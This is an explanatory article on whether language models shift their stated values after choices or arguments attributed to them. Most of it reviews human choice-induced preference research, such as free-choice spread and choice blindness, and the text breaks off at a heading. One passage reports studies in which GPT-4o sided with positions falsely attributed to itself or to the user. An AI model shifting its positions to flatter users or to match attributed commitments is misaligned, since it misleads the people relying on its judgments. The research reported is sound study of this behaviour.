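# Do language models shift their stated values after committing to choices?

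## What counts as a shift in a model's stated values?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer when asked for their opinion, and the answer can change within a single conversation. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate a carbon tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the model answers 4. The researcher then asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the tax, and the model writes one. When the researcher repeats the first question word for word, the model answers 6.

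People, too, sometimes come to favour an option after choosing it, or a position after arguing for it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s and still disagree about how often it happens and why. Since 2025, researchers have run versions of these psychology experiments on language models. A move from 4 to 6 is hard to interpret because several things can affect it. The essay's arguments for a carbon tax might sway any reader. Writing the essay might also affect the model, apart from the arguments. And the model wrote it on request, which should weaken the effect if models resemble people as the classic theories describe them.

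### What a chat model reads

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it reads its whole context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. On some models the window holds up to a million tokens. Every finished reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so when the model gives its second rating, it is reading the original question, its answer of 4, the request for the essay, the essay, and the question again. Some models also reread the reasoning they wrote before earlier replies. With others, the software removes that reasoning, so two models can write the same essay but have different records of how they came to write it when they give the second rating.

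Software called a chat template joins the messages into a single sequence and puts special markers around each one, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. The markers give each message's role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The markers differ between model families. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists them for each model in its experiment, which holds a passage constant and changes only the role tag around it.

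A model may not have written the turns labeled as its own in a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers normally send the full history with every request, and that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. A researcher can write the carbon tax essay by hand and insert it as an assistant turn. A "commitment" in these experiments is therefore an earlier choice, argument or agreement that the conversation attributes to the model, whether or not the model produced it.

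Many models register only weakly, or not at all, whether a text is attributed to them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and examined the internal representations of 25 models with downloadable weights. In 13 models, these representations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Only seven of those 13 could also identify "their" message when asked who wrote it. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text in the assistant's message and at most 0.07 for text elsewhere. So if an essay shifts a model's ratings equally whether it appears in the user's message or the assistant's, authorship may have no influence on the model's opinions, or the model may have barely registered the attribution.

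None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that every conversation shares. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) separates two ways for a model to take in new material: it can compute a temporary memory from its context, or developers can fine-tune it, which writes the material into the weights. The distinction is less sharp mathematically, because *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that running a standard block of such a network with some context is equivalent to running it without the context and with slightly altered weights in one layer. But the altered weights are only a way of describing the computation and are never saved. A new conversation with none of the earlier text starts from the original weights, and the expected answer about the carbon tax is 4 again. For a shift to last beyond the conversation, there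 must be a further step, such as fine-tuning the model on its own output.

### Saying, doing and being disposed to

A stated value is what a model says it prefers, approves of or believes when asked. Behaviour is what it does, such as which tool it calls or which task it takes on. Both reflect dispositions stored in the weights, meaning how the model would answer and act in any context it might be given. One conversation shows those dispositions in only one context.

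Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, formally define the first two. A shift in stated belief is a change in the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ with no context to $p(y \mid x, c)$ after some context $c$ has built up. For behaviour, an action takes the place of the answer. Stated beliefs and actions can shift at different rates. After debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted in 24.9% of cases and its actions in 40.0%, while GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% and its actions in 40.6%.

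Economists have long compared what people say they want (stated preference) with what their choices imply (revealed preference). Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and compared the answers with choices in concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. But when the swerve would hit two people, it had the car drive straight on. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete reversal). They left Claude out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies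 to about 84% of the general questions.

Those averages call for some caution. One of the general questions asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. The answer is a belief about people, so a model can say yes and still pick the richer candidate without going against its values. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the "revealed" choices were also hypothetical, since no model was steering a car. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start work on whichever task they picked.

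The answer options matter as well. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends". When only the general questions offered these options, the rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities rose, for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the scenarios offered them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. A forced choice makes an indifferent model appear to have a preference. It also makes the model's answer easy to change, and a change between two options it barely distinguished is weak evidence of a shift in its values.

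Gu and colleagues also mention in passing that each prompt needs a fresh chat, because a model that has already stated a principle tends to keep its later choices consistent with it. The commitment experiments study this effect, which Gu and colleagues treated as contamination.

### Three subtractions

Each effect is a difference between average answers to the same question over many runs. The figures below are for an invented example in which a model rates the carbon tax 4.0 on average when it reads no essay.

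| Contrast | What to subtract | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift | Rating with the essay in the window, minus rating without it | 5.6 − 4.0 = 1.6 |
| Ownership effect | Rating when the essay is the model's own, minus rating when the same essay is someone else's | 5.6 − 5.2 = 0.4 |
| Choice effect | Rating when the model "freely chose" to write it, minus rating when someone ordered it | 5.9 − 5.6 = 0.3 |

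In this example, another author's essay moves the rating by 1.2 points, from 4.0 to 5.2. This is the content effect, which comes from what the text says, regardless of who wrote it. The remaining 0.4 points of the 1.6-point total are the ownership effect. An experiment that measures only the total cannot separate the two effects, and a model with no ownership effect could produce the same total.

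The size of the ownership effect depends on which other author the model is compared with. Models often lean towards their users' opinions, so an essay by the user may sway a model even though the model didn't write it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) took positions on moral dilemmas that a model had not favoured and attributed them to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o then gave the attributed position a higher probability than its original favourite in 91% of trials when the position was attributed to the model, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The ownership effect is therefore 47 points compared with the user and 74 points compared with another AI.

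The effect of choice is harder to isolate because experimenters vary choice by changing the instructions. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays about Vladimir Putin. In some runs, they told it that it could freely choose which side to argue, though one side would be more useful to them. In other runs, they demanded a particular side. The prompts are worded differently, and the model may write a different essay after each. Pasting the same essay under both prompts would remove the difference in essays, but the difference in wording would remain because the wording is the manipulation.

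### Putting a number on an opinion

The plainest measure is to ask for a rating many times and average the replies, since a model that samples its words at random will not always give the same digit. A finer measure reads the probabilities directly. Before it produces a digit, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wang and Koch took the logarithms of these probabilities for the digits 1 to 7, written $\ell_i$, and rescaled them so that the seven probabilities sum to one:

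$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}e^{\ell_j}}$$

The expected rating is then $\sum_i i\,P(i)$. Suppose the probability of a 4 falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of a 5 rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected rating rises from 4.1 to 4.4, but the most likely answer is still 4, so asking once would probably not reveal the change.

Not every company exposes token probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wang and Koch had to estimate the distribution from 20 sampled answers per question. The first token also doesn't always contain the answer, since a reply may open with "My answer is", as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that in chat models the first-token probabilities often disagree with the answer the model then writes. One remedy is to fix the opening phrase and read the token that follows.

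A model's survey answers also depend on the wording of the questions and the order and labels of the options. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) relies on probabilities partly because self-reports vary with minor changes in instructions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected self-reported values but hardly affected decisions in scenarios. This is compatible with the swerving car example, which changed the facts of the case and not just the phrasing. Subtracting one condition's ratings from the other's cancels any quirk of format that both share, such as one that adds half a point to every rating. Even so, a shift deserves little weight if it is no larger than the one a paraphrase would cause.

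To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often report an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. This measure suits models less well than people, because a modest change in a model's stated opinion can produce a very large $d$. In a human experiment, the standard deviation comes mostly from differences between people. In a typical model experiment, it comes from repeated runs of one model, whose answers may hardly vary. A shift of half a point on a seven-point scale gives a $d$ of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a $d$ of 5 if it is 0.1.

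### What models make possible

Psychologists can't observe what a person who made a choice would have thought without it, so they compare groups of different people. A participant who rates something twice may also remember the first rating. With a language model, researchers can run the same model on the same text as often as they like, with and without the choice, and they can change only the name on an essay.

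Researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and measured each model's confidence from its answer probabilities. They then asked again, with the first answer visible in the context window in half of the conditions and replaced by "xx" in the other half. When the answer was hidden, the researchers knew how confident the model had been, but the model had no record of its confidence or its answer. They describe this situation as impossible to create with human participants. Whatever leaning produced the first answer is still in the weights in both halves, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. The conditions where the answer is hidden and the model gets no new information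 also serve as a baseline, because any change of answer there comes from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

This way of erasing the model's original answer is imperfect because the second prompt includes the statement that the answer "has been replaced by xx". That statement is odd in a conversation, and it appears in only one half of the comparison.

### Terms from the human research

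Most of the vocabulary for describing these shifts comes from two theories. Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957, holds that people find it unpleasant when their acts and attitudes conflict, so they change one to fit the other. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's, and it doesn't require any discomfort. In both theories it matters whether the person chose the act, because an order is enough to explain an act whatever the person's attitudes.

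Psychologists have tested these ideas with three main procedures, two of which are free choice and induced compliance. In the free-choice procedure, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Researchers check whether the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. In induced compliance, an experimenter leads people to argue or act against their own view and then asks them what they think. The carbon tax essay is a version of this, though a strict version would start with a model that opposes the tax.

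In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and many people fail to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested fifteen models in a similar way, telling each that it had preferred the response it had just rejected, while its actual choice was still in the context window.

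## Do people come to prefer what they have chosen?

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) reported the first free-choice experiment, which tested a prediction of cognitive dissonance theory. According to the theory, the good features of a rejected option conflict with the choice, so people's preferences should shift towards what they chose. The shift should be larger when the two options were nearly equal at the start, because the rejected option then has more in its favour.

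### Toasters, lamps and radios

Brehm recruited 225 women from psychology classes at the University of Minnesota and told them they were doing consumer research and would be paid with a product. Each student inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, and rated how desirable each one was from 1 to 8. The experimenter then offered her a choice between two of them, selected supposedly at random but actually based on her ratings. One was always a product she had rated fairly high. The other was rated about half a point to one and a half points lower for a close choice, and two or three points lower for a lopsided one.

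The experimenter boxed the product the student had chosen and put it with her belongings, so that she would believe she was getting it. The student then read invented research reports on four of the products, each listing a few good and bad points, and rated all eight products again. This time she received the rating scales one at a time, which made it harder to copy her earlier answers. A control group of 30 students got a product as a gift, without choosing.

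Researchers now call the outcome measure the "spread". It is the rise in the chosen item's rating minus the rise in the rejected item's rating:

$$\text{spread}=(C_2-C_1)-(R_2-R_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the first and second ratings of the chosen item, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are those of the rejected item. If the chosen item's rating rises by 0.3 and the rejected item's rating falls by 0.6, the spread is 0.9.

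High ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise when people rate things a second time. Brehm estimated this drift from the products that were not part of the choice, and subtracted it. The remaining changes were:

| Condition | Chosen (or gift) product | Rejected product | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice, no reports on the pair | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Lopsided choice, no reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
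| Close choice, reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Lopsided choice, reports on the pair | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gift, report on the gift | 0.00 | | |

Ratings of the chosen and rejected products moved further apart when students had first rated the two similarly than when they had clearly preferred one, although the difference was statistically significant only among students who had read about both products. Students who were given a product without choosing it didn't change their rating of it, so owning a product wasn't enough to make them like it more.

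These figures cover 147 of the 225 students. Brehm analysed 30 others separately because they had chosen between similar products, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. He left out the other 48, who had picked the product they had rated lower. This seemed harmless, since their ratings had also moved, if anything, in favour of what they picked.

### Spread without any change of preference

Psychologists repeated the experiment for fifty years and kept finding a spread. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the procedure would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

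Suppose a student rates a toaster and a lamp 5 each. She really values the toaster at 5.5 and the lamp at 4.5, but ratings are imprecise and these two happened to come out level. When the experimenter offers her both, she takes the toaster. Later she rates them again, accurately this time, and gives the toaster 5.5 and the lamp 4.5:

$$\text{spread}=(5.5-5)-(4.5-5)=1$$

Her preferences are the same as before. The first ratings were wrong, and her choice showed which way they were wrong.

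Testing more people does not average this error away, because people tend to choose what they like. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which product to label "chosen", the spread would be +1 half the time and −1 the other half, averaging zero. If students with these preferences instead choose for themselves and take the toaster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Imprecise second ratings would scatter individual results around 0.6 but would not change the average, as long as the rating errors average zero.

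Chen and Risen also gave a general proof. They assumed that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that choices at least partly follow preferences. Suppose that in the first ratings everyone puts item $x$ above item $y$ by $\delta$ points, and call the gap in the second ratings $D$. Those who choose $x$ probably like it more, relative to $y$, than those who choose $y$:

$$E[D\mid x \text{ chosen}]>E[D]>E[D\mid y \text{ chosen}]$$

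If the average gap is still $\delta$, it has widened for people who chose $x$ and narrowed or reversed for people who chose $y$. Both changes count as spread in favour of the chosen item.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. One problem is that the average gap does not stay at $\delta$ when ratings are noisy. A gap that partly reflects error tends to shrink when the items are rated again, and this can offset the artificial spread. In the toaster example, the two items start with equal ratings, so there is no gap to shrink. Many free-choice experiments also use pairs with equal or nearly equal ratings.

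The objection to Brehm's analysis also holds, because leaving out the 48 students biased the comparison. The students who remained had favoured the same product in both their ratings and their choice. The comparison group made no choice, so it still included people who would have chosen against their ratings. The 48 did move towards the product they picked, but the artifact would produce that shift too. The correction for drift doesn't solve the problem, because it predicts the second rating from the first without accounting for the choice.

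Even the larger spread after close choices, which looked like good evidence for dissonance, can appear when preferences don't change. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and ran the simulated experiment 10,000 times. Close choices produced a clear spread and lopsided ones hardly any, because when someone has rated one item far above another, the choice adds little to what the experimenter already knows. Studies of what strengthens the effect have the same problem. People may choose more carefully when a choice is important, so their choices follow their preferences more closely and the artificial spread grows.

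The error is easiest to see in an experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys that Egan, Santos and Bloom published in 2007. They found three stickers or sweets, A, B and C, that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, offered a choice between A and B, and then offered a choice between the rejected one and C. Children who had rejected B chose it over C only 37% of the time, which seemed to show that rejecting B had made them like it less. But Chen and Risen point out that children with fixed preferences should choose B about a third of the time, not half. If a child prefers A to B, the possible orders are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, and C ranks above B in two of the three.

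Researchers can make the same mistake with language models whose ratings vary from run to run if they sort the runs by what the model picked.

### Measuring the artifact, or removing it

One way to correct for the artificial spread is to measure it and subtract it. Everyone rates the items twice and faces the same choice, but one group chooses after the first rating (rate-choose-rate) and the other after the second (rate-rate-choose). In the second group, the choice comes too late to cause any change between the ratings.

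Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice, and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. One group chose between the two rankings, and the other chose after both. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 places in the second, a difference that was not significant. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data as earlier studies had, dropping the students who chose the ninth-ranked print from the first group only. This made choice appear to have a significant effect (p = 0.046).

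The choices may not have mattered enough to the students, since each made twelve and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would get whatever they chose. The spread was 1.94 places compared with 0.94, so choosing could account for a difference of one place, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

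Another solution is to make people choose blind, so that their choices can't reflect what they already like. In Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan's *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs that supposedly flashed on the screen too fast to read. Izuma and Murayama explain that the flashes lasted two milliseconds and contained only nonsense strings. Participants then saw which destination they had "chosen". Their ratings of those destinations rose, but ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

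It is debatable whether people in this procedure were choosing. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cites Holden's objection that a choice made without comparing the options is too far from real decisions to count as one. The holidays were also imaginary, and the procedure relied on deception. *Does choice change preferences?*, a report on a large preregistered experiment, lists hypothetical stakes, deception and unreliable measures of preference among the typical problems in this literature.

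### How much survives

Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that controlled for the artifact and found an effect size $d$ of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had put the effect at 0.61.

Four experiments are not many, but eight years later *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs and a total of 2,191 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated the estimate. If spreads follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that about 66% of people who have made a choice show more spread than the average person who hasn't. So choosing does seem to change preferences, by about two-thirds as much as the older literature suggested.

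That estimate depends on corrections, some of which are incomplete. In a design by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people never choose between two items, $a$ and $b$, which they have rated equally. They choose between $a$ and something better, and between $b$ and something worse, so they will probably reject $a$ and accept $b$. Izuma and Murayama object that people's preferences still affect these choices. Someone who rejects $a$ for an item only slightly better probably likes $a$ a little less than the rating implied. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treated every $a$ as rejected and every $b$ as chosen, regardless of the actual choices, they still found a change. That analysis avoids the artifact, but it labels some items wrongly, so it can't be used to measure the size of the effect.

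### Choices that people never made

A more direct solution is to randomize which option people believe they chose, as the choice blindness experiments do. Johansson and colleagues showed 40 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face instead of the chosen one. The participant explained why it was more attractive, then rated both faces. Later, participants chose again from every pair, this time without any swaps, and then rated each face on its own.

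Participants spotted 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw their original choice again during the first rating. At the debriefing, they said something had felt odd about a further 13%. They never mentioned the other two-thirds.

The swaps changed later choices. Participants picked the same face the second time on 93.3% of ordinary trials but on only 56.6% of trials with a swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, the face they had originally chosen was rated 1.2 points higher than the other face after an ordinary trial and 0.2 points higher after a swap. Since the swaps were random, real preferences should have been about the same on both kinds of trial, so Chen and Risen's artifact can't explain the difference.

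This protection holds only while the analysis includes every trial. Johansson and colleagues also report that participants stuck with their original face on 82.5% of the trials where they noticed the swap and 43.8% of those where they didn't. People with a clear favourite are probably more likely both to notice a swap and to pick the same face again, so this comparison again sorts people by what they already prefer. The difference therefore doesn't establish that failing to notice a swap changes the preference.

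Extra time spent looking at the swapped face doesn't explain the effect by itself, although people often come to like things simply by seeing them more. In a second experiment, 20 participants held either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing which it was. When they had held the rejected face, they later repeated their original choice on 78.3% of trials. Another 20 participants, who mistakenly believed they had chosen the face in their hand, did so on about 62%. These participants had also given reasons for liking the face, as people do at greater length in the essay-writing experiments. Giving reasons might therefore explain the effect, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate its influence from that of the belief.

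Johansson and colleagues call their effect on final ratings (effect size 0.73) considerably stronger than Izuma and Murayama's (0.26), but the two numbers measure different things. Johansson's compares ordinary trials, which confirm the real choice, with swapped trials, which contradict it, so it combines two influences that work in opposite directions. Izuma and Murayama's comes from corrected free-choice experiments, which compare having chosen with not having chosen and so measure only one influence. Johansson's analysis also treats 240 trials by 40 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

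Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, separately measured how explaining a real choice and explaining a swapped one affected later ratings. They ran a computer version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps. On some trials participants only chose a face, and on others they also explained either their real choice or a swapped one. About six minutes later they rated each face on its own. When they had only made a choice, they rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations higher than the rejected one. The gap was 0.23 larger (0.91) when they had explained their real choice and 0.30 smaller (0.38) when they had explained a swapped one. This experiment also avoided a weakness in the Swedish one, where participants always rated first the face they had supposedly chosen.

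People might guard their moral views more closely than their judgments of attractiveness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree) in a survey on a clipboard. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be.

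When the experimenter asked people to read out and discuss their answers, they corrected about 47% of the reversals, and 69% of people let at least one stand. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. An undetected reversal moved a person's position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People missed reversals of even their strongest opinions, including 31.4% of those where the original rating was at either end of the scale. The experiment shows what people will accept and defend in a conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether their views changed, because Hall and colleagues did not have them fill in the survey again.

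The evidence conflicts on whether such reversals affect voting. Swedish researchers reported that swapping people's political answers shifted their voting intentions, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) saw no such shift when they tried the method in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Participants there were also less confident in swapped answers than in their real ones, even when they did not report the swap.

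### Unnoticed or unreported?

That drop in confidence suggests that some people sense a swap without mentioning it. How many people speak up also depends heavily on the setting. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected 12% of swapped political answers in a paper survey and 41% in a second experiment with a different set-up. One explanation in the paper is that people know computers malfunction but have never seen a paper form change its wording. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) reports that participants detected 40.5% of 264 swaps. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. An experimenter who seems incompetent gives people a harmless explanation for the wrong photograph, and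 perhaps makes it less awkward to point out.

Pupils widen when people are surprised, so pupil size may reveal surprise that people don't report. Johansson and colleagues cited recordings, then unpublished, in which participants' pupils widened on the swaps they reported but not on the unreported ones. They concluded that people were unaware of the unreported swaps. Because these swaps didn't seem to disturb participants, they also concluded that self-perception explains the preference change better than dissonance does. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 64 participants in total, in which pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people reported the swap. Participants also failed to report swaps they had detected.

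This seriously challenges the idea that people are blind to their own choices, though participants in the 2025 experiments had more chances to notice the swaps. They saw eight swaps in thirty trials and had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking. Some of the pupil comparisons are also small, with only eleven people in one group. The change in later choices still stands, since that comparison includes both noticed and unnoticed swaps, but its cause is less clear. Some participants may have known that the face was the wrong one, praised it anyway, and then made later choices that matched what they had said. The argument for self-perception also loses its main support, although a widened pupil shows surprise or arousal and not necessarily the discomfort that dissonance theory requires.

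### How long it lasts, and whether memory matters

Taya and colleagues asked their participants to rate the faces again about two weeks later, and 25 did. The leads were now 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55 standard deviations for the three kinds of trial, so the effect of the swaps had disappeared. By contrast, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, participants in a 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

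Izuma and Murayama doubt the three-year result. Sharot and colleagues used a rate-rate-choose control, but its choices came three years after the others. Those later choices may have been more or less noisy, which would change the size of the artifact. Sharot and colleagues also reported a significant difference between the two conditions in the first session but not in the later one. The safest reading is that the effect lasts for minutes, with no good evidence yet that it lasts for years.

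Researchers have also asked whether people need to remember a choice for it to affect them. A 2001 experiment compared patients with amnesia to people with normal memory, and other experiments checked whether participants could recall what they had picked. All these experiments used the uncorrected procedure. Izuma and Murayama point out that people in a rate-rate-choose group show a spread before they have made any choice. Spread in someone who has forgotten the choice may therefore come entirely from the artifact.

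In the blind choice and face experiments, participants come to favour something they never chose, so what people believe about their choice clearly matters. Johansson and colleagues conclude that preferences change because people believe they made a choice, not because of the act of choosing.

### Discovering a preference or acquiring one

Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly viewed the spread as a way of reducing dissonance. On that view, choosing distorts people's preferences because they adjust their opinions to justify their choice. But choosing could also refine a preference, since someone who has to decide between two prints might look at them more closely, discover that one is better, and rate them more accurately afterwards.

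The rate-rate-choose control can't separate dissonance from refinement, in which comparing two items makes people's ratings of them more accurate. People in the rate-choose-rate group have compared the items before they rate them again, while people in the control group have not. If the comparison refines their ratings, the spread in the first group will be larger, as it would be with dissonance. Chen and Risen mention learning and drifting preferences as possible reasons for the extra spread in their second experiment. Some of the 0.40 in the later meta-analysis may therefore be due to refinement. Blind choices leave much less room for it, since participants can't learn anything about two holidays by looking at nonsense strings. Blind-choice experiments suggest that a choice can change a preference without improving it, but they don't show how often this happens when people can see what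 they are choosing.

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, suggest that people learn what they like partly by choosing. In their model, a preference is a point $p$ in a space of attributes, such as the bitterness and colour of a beer. The closer an option is to $p$, the higher its score $a_i$ and the more likely the model is to choose it:

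$$P(i)=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

After choosing option $c$, the model moves $p$ a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that would have made this choice more probable:

$$p \leftarrow p+\eta\,\frac{\partial \log P(c)}{\partial p}$$

Hornsby and Love started the model with no preference between two kinds of option and let it make 10,000 choices. It happened to pick one kind more often early on, which made it more likely to pick that kind again, and it ended with a strong preference for it. Because the model had no preference at the start, it makes little sense to call this a distortion.

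The model also predicts that a choice will affect opinions on related matters. To test this, Hornsby and Love had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. Each participant then learned one of the chosen candidate's political beliefs, for instance on abortion, and was more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. A preference for cats is almost no evidence of a person's views on abortion, so this result is hard to explain as people discovering what they already thought. The process in the model may still not be the cause, because people may simply give more weight to the opinions of a candidate they have backed.

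## Do people come to believe what they have been induced to argue?

In induced-compliance experiments, people say something they think is false or argue for a policy they oppose, so the task conflicts with their convictions in a way that choosing between a toaster and a lamp doesn't. Psychologists were running such experiments before dissonance theory existed. In 1954 Janis and King reported that people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view, and moved further than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. They thought the speakers had convinced themselves by coming up with new arguments.

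### One dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested a different explanation. They gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of deliberately dull work. Each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over and said it compared people who arrived with no expectations, like this student, with people who had first heard from a hired helper that the tasks were fun.

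In two of the three groups, the experimenter then pretended to be embarrassed and said that his usual helper had cancelled and the next participant was already waiting. He asked the student to stand in and to be on call in future, offering $1 in one group and $20 in the other. The student then told the waiting woman, who was working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. When she replied that a friend had found them boring, most of the men insisted that the tasks were interesting. The control group did not meet her.

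Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group the student was in asked him what he thought of the tasks. The interview was supposedly part of the psychology department's survey of its experiments, so the student had no obvious reason to keep up the story.

| Group (20 men each) | How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | Would you do a similar experiment? (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | −0.62 |
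| Paid $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Men paid $1 to praise the tasks rated them more enjoyable than the control group did (p = 0.02) and more enjoyable than the men paid $20 did (p = 0.03). Answers to the other question had the same pattern but varied too much for the differences to be significant.

Dissonance theory had predicted this order. A man who found the tasks dull and called them fun has two pieces of knowledge that conflict. Anything that explains why he said it, such as a payment, fits with what he did. Festinger and Carlsmith call the sum of the conflicting elements $D$ and the sum of the fitting ones $C$, and treat the amount of dissonance as depending on

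$$\frac{D}{D+C}$$

Suppose that $D$ is 6. If a dollar and the wish to be helpful add up to a $C$ of 2, the ratio is 0.75. If $20 raises $C$ to 10, the ratio falls to 0.375. The man with $20 can tell himself that he did it for the money, but the man with $1 has a poor excuse, and the easiest way for him to resolve the conflict is to decide that the pegs weren't so bad. Psychologists call this insufficient justification. A man's opinion should change most when the payment is barely enough to get him to agree.

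Janis and King's explanation could also account for the result if the men paid $1 had argued harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know the payments scored each one on its content, persuasiveness and how much time the man spent talking about the tasks. The men paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure, so greater effort doesn't explain why the men paid $1 changed more.

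The exclusions are a weaker point. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some were suspicious and some refused the money. Two, both in the $1 group, told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Men who refuse to praise a task, or who admit that it was boring, may well be the ones who disliked it most. The groups were small enough for these exclusions to matter. If all 11 had rated the tasks like the average man in the control group, the gap between the two paid groups would have shrunk from 1.4 points to 1.0.

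### Bem's observer

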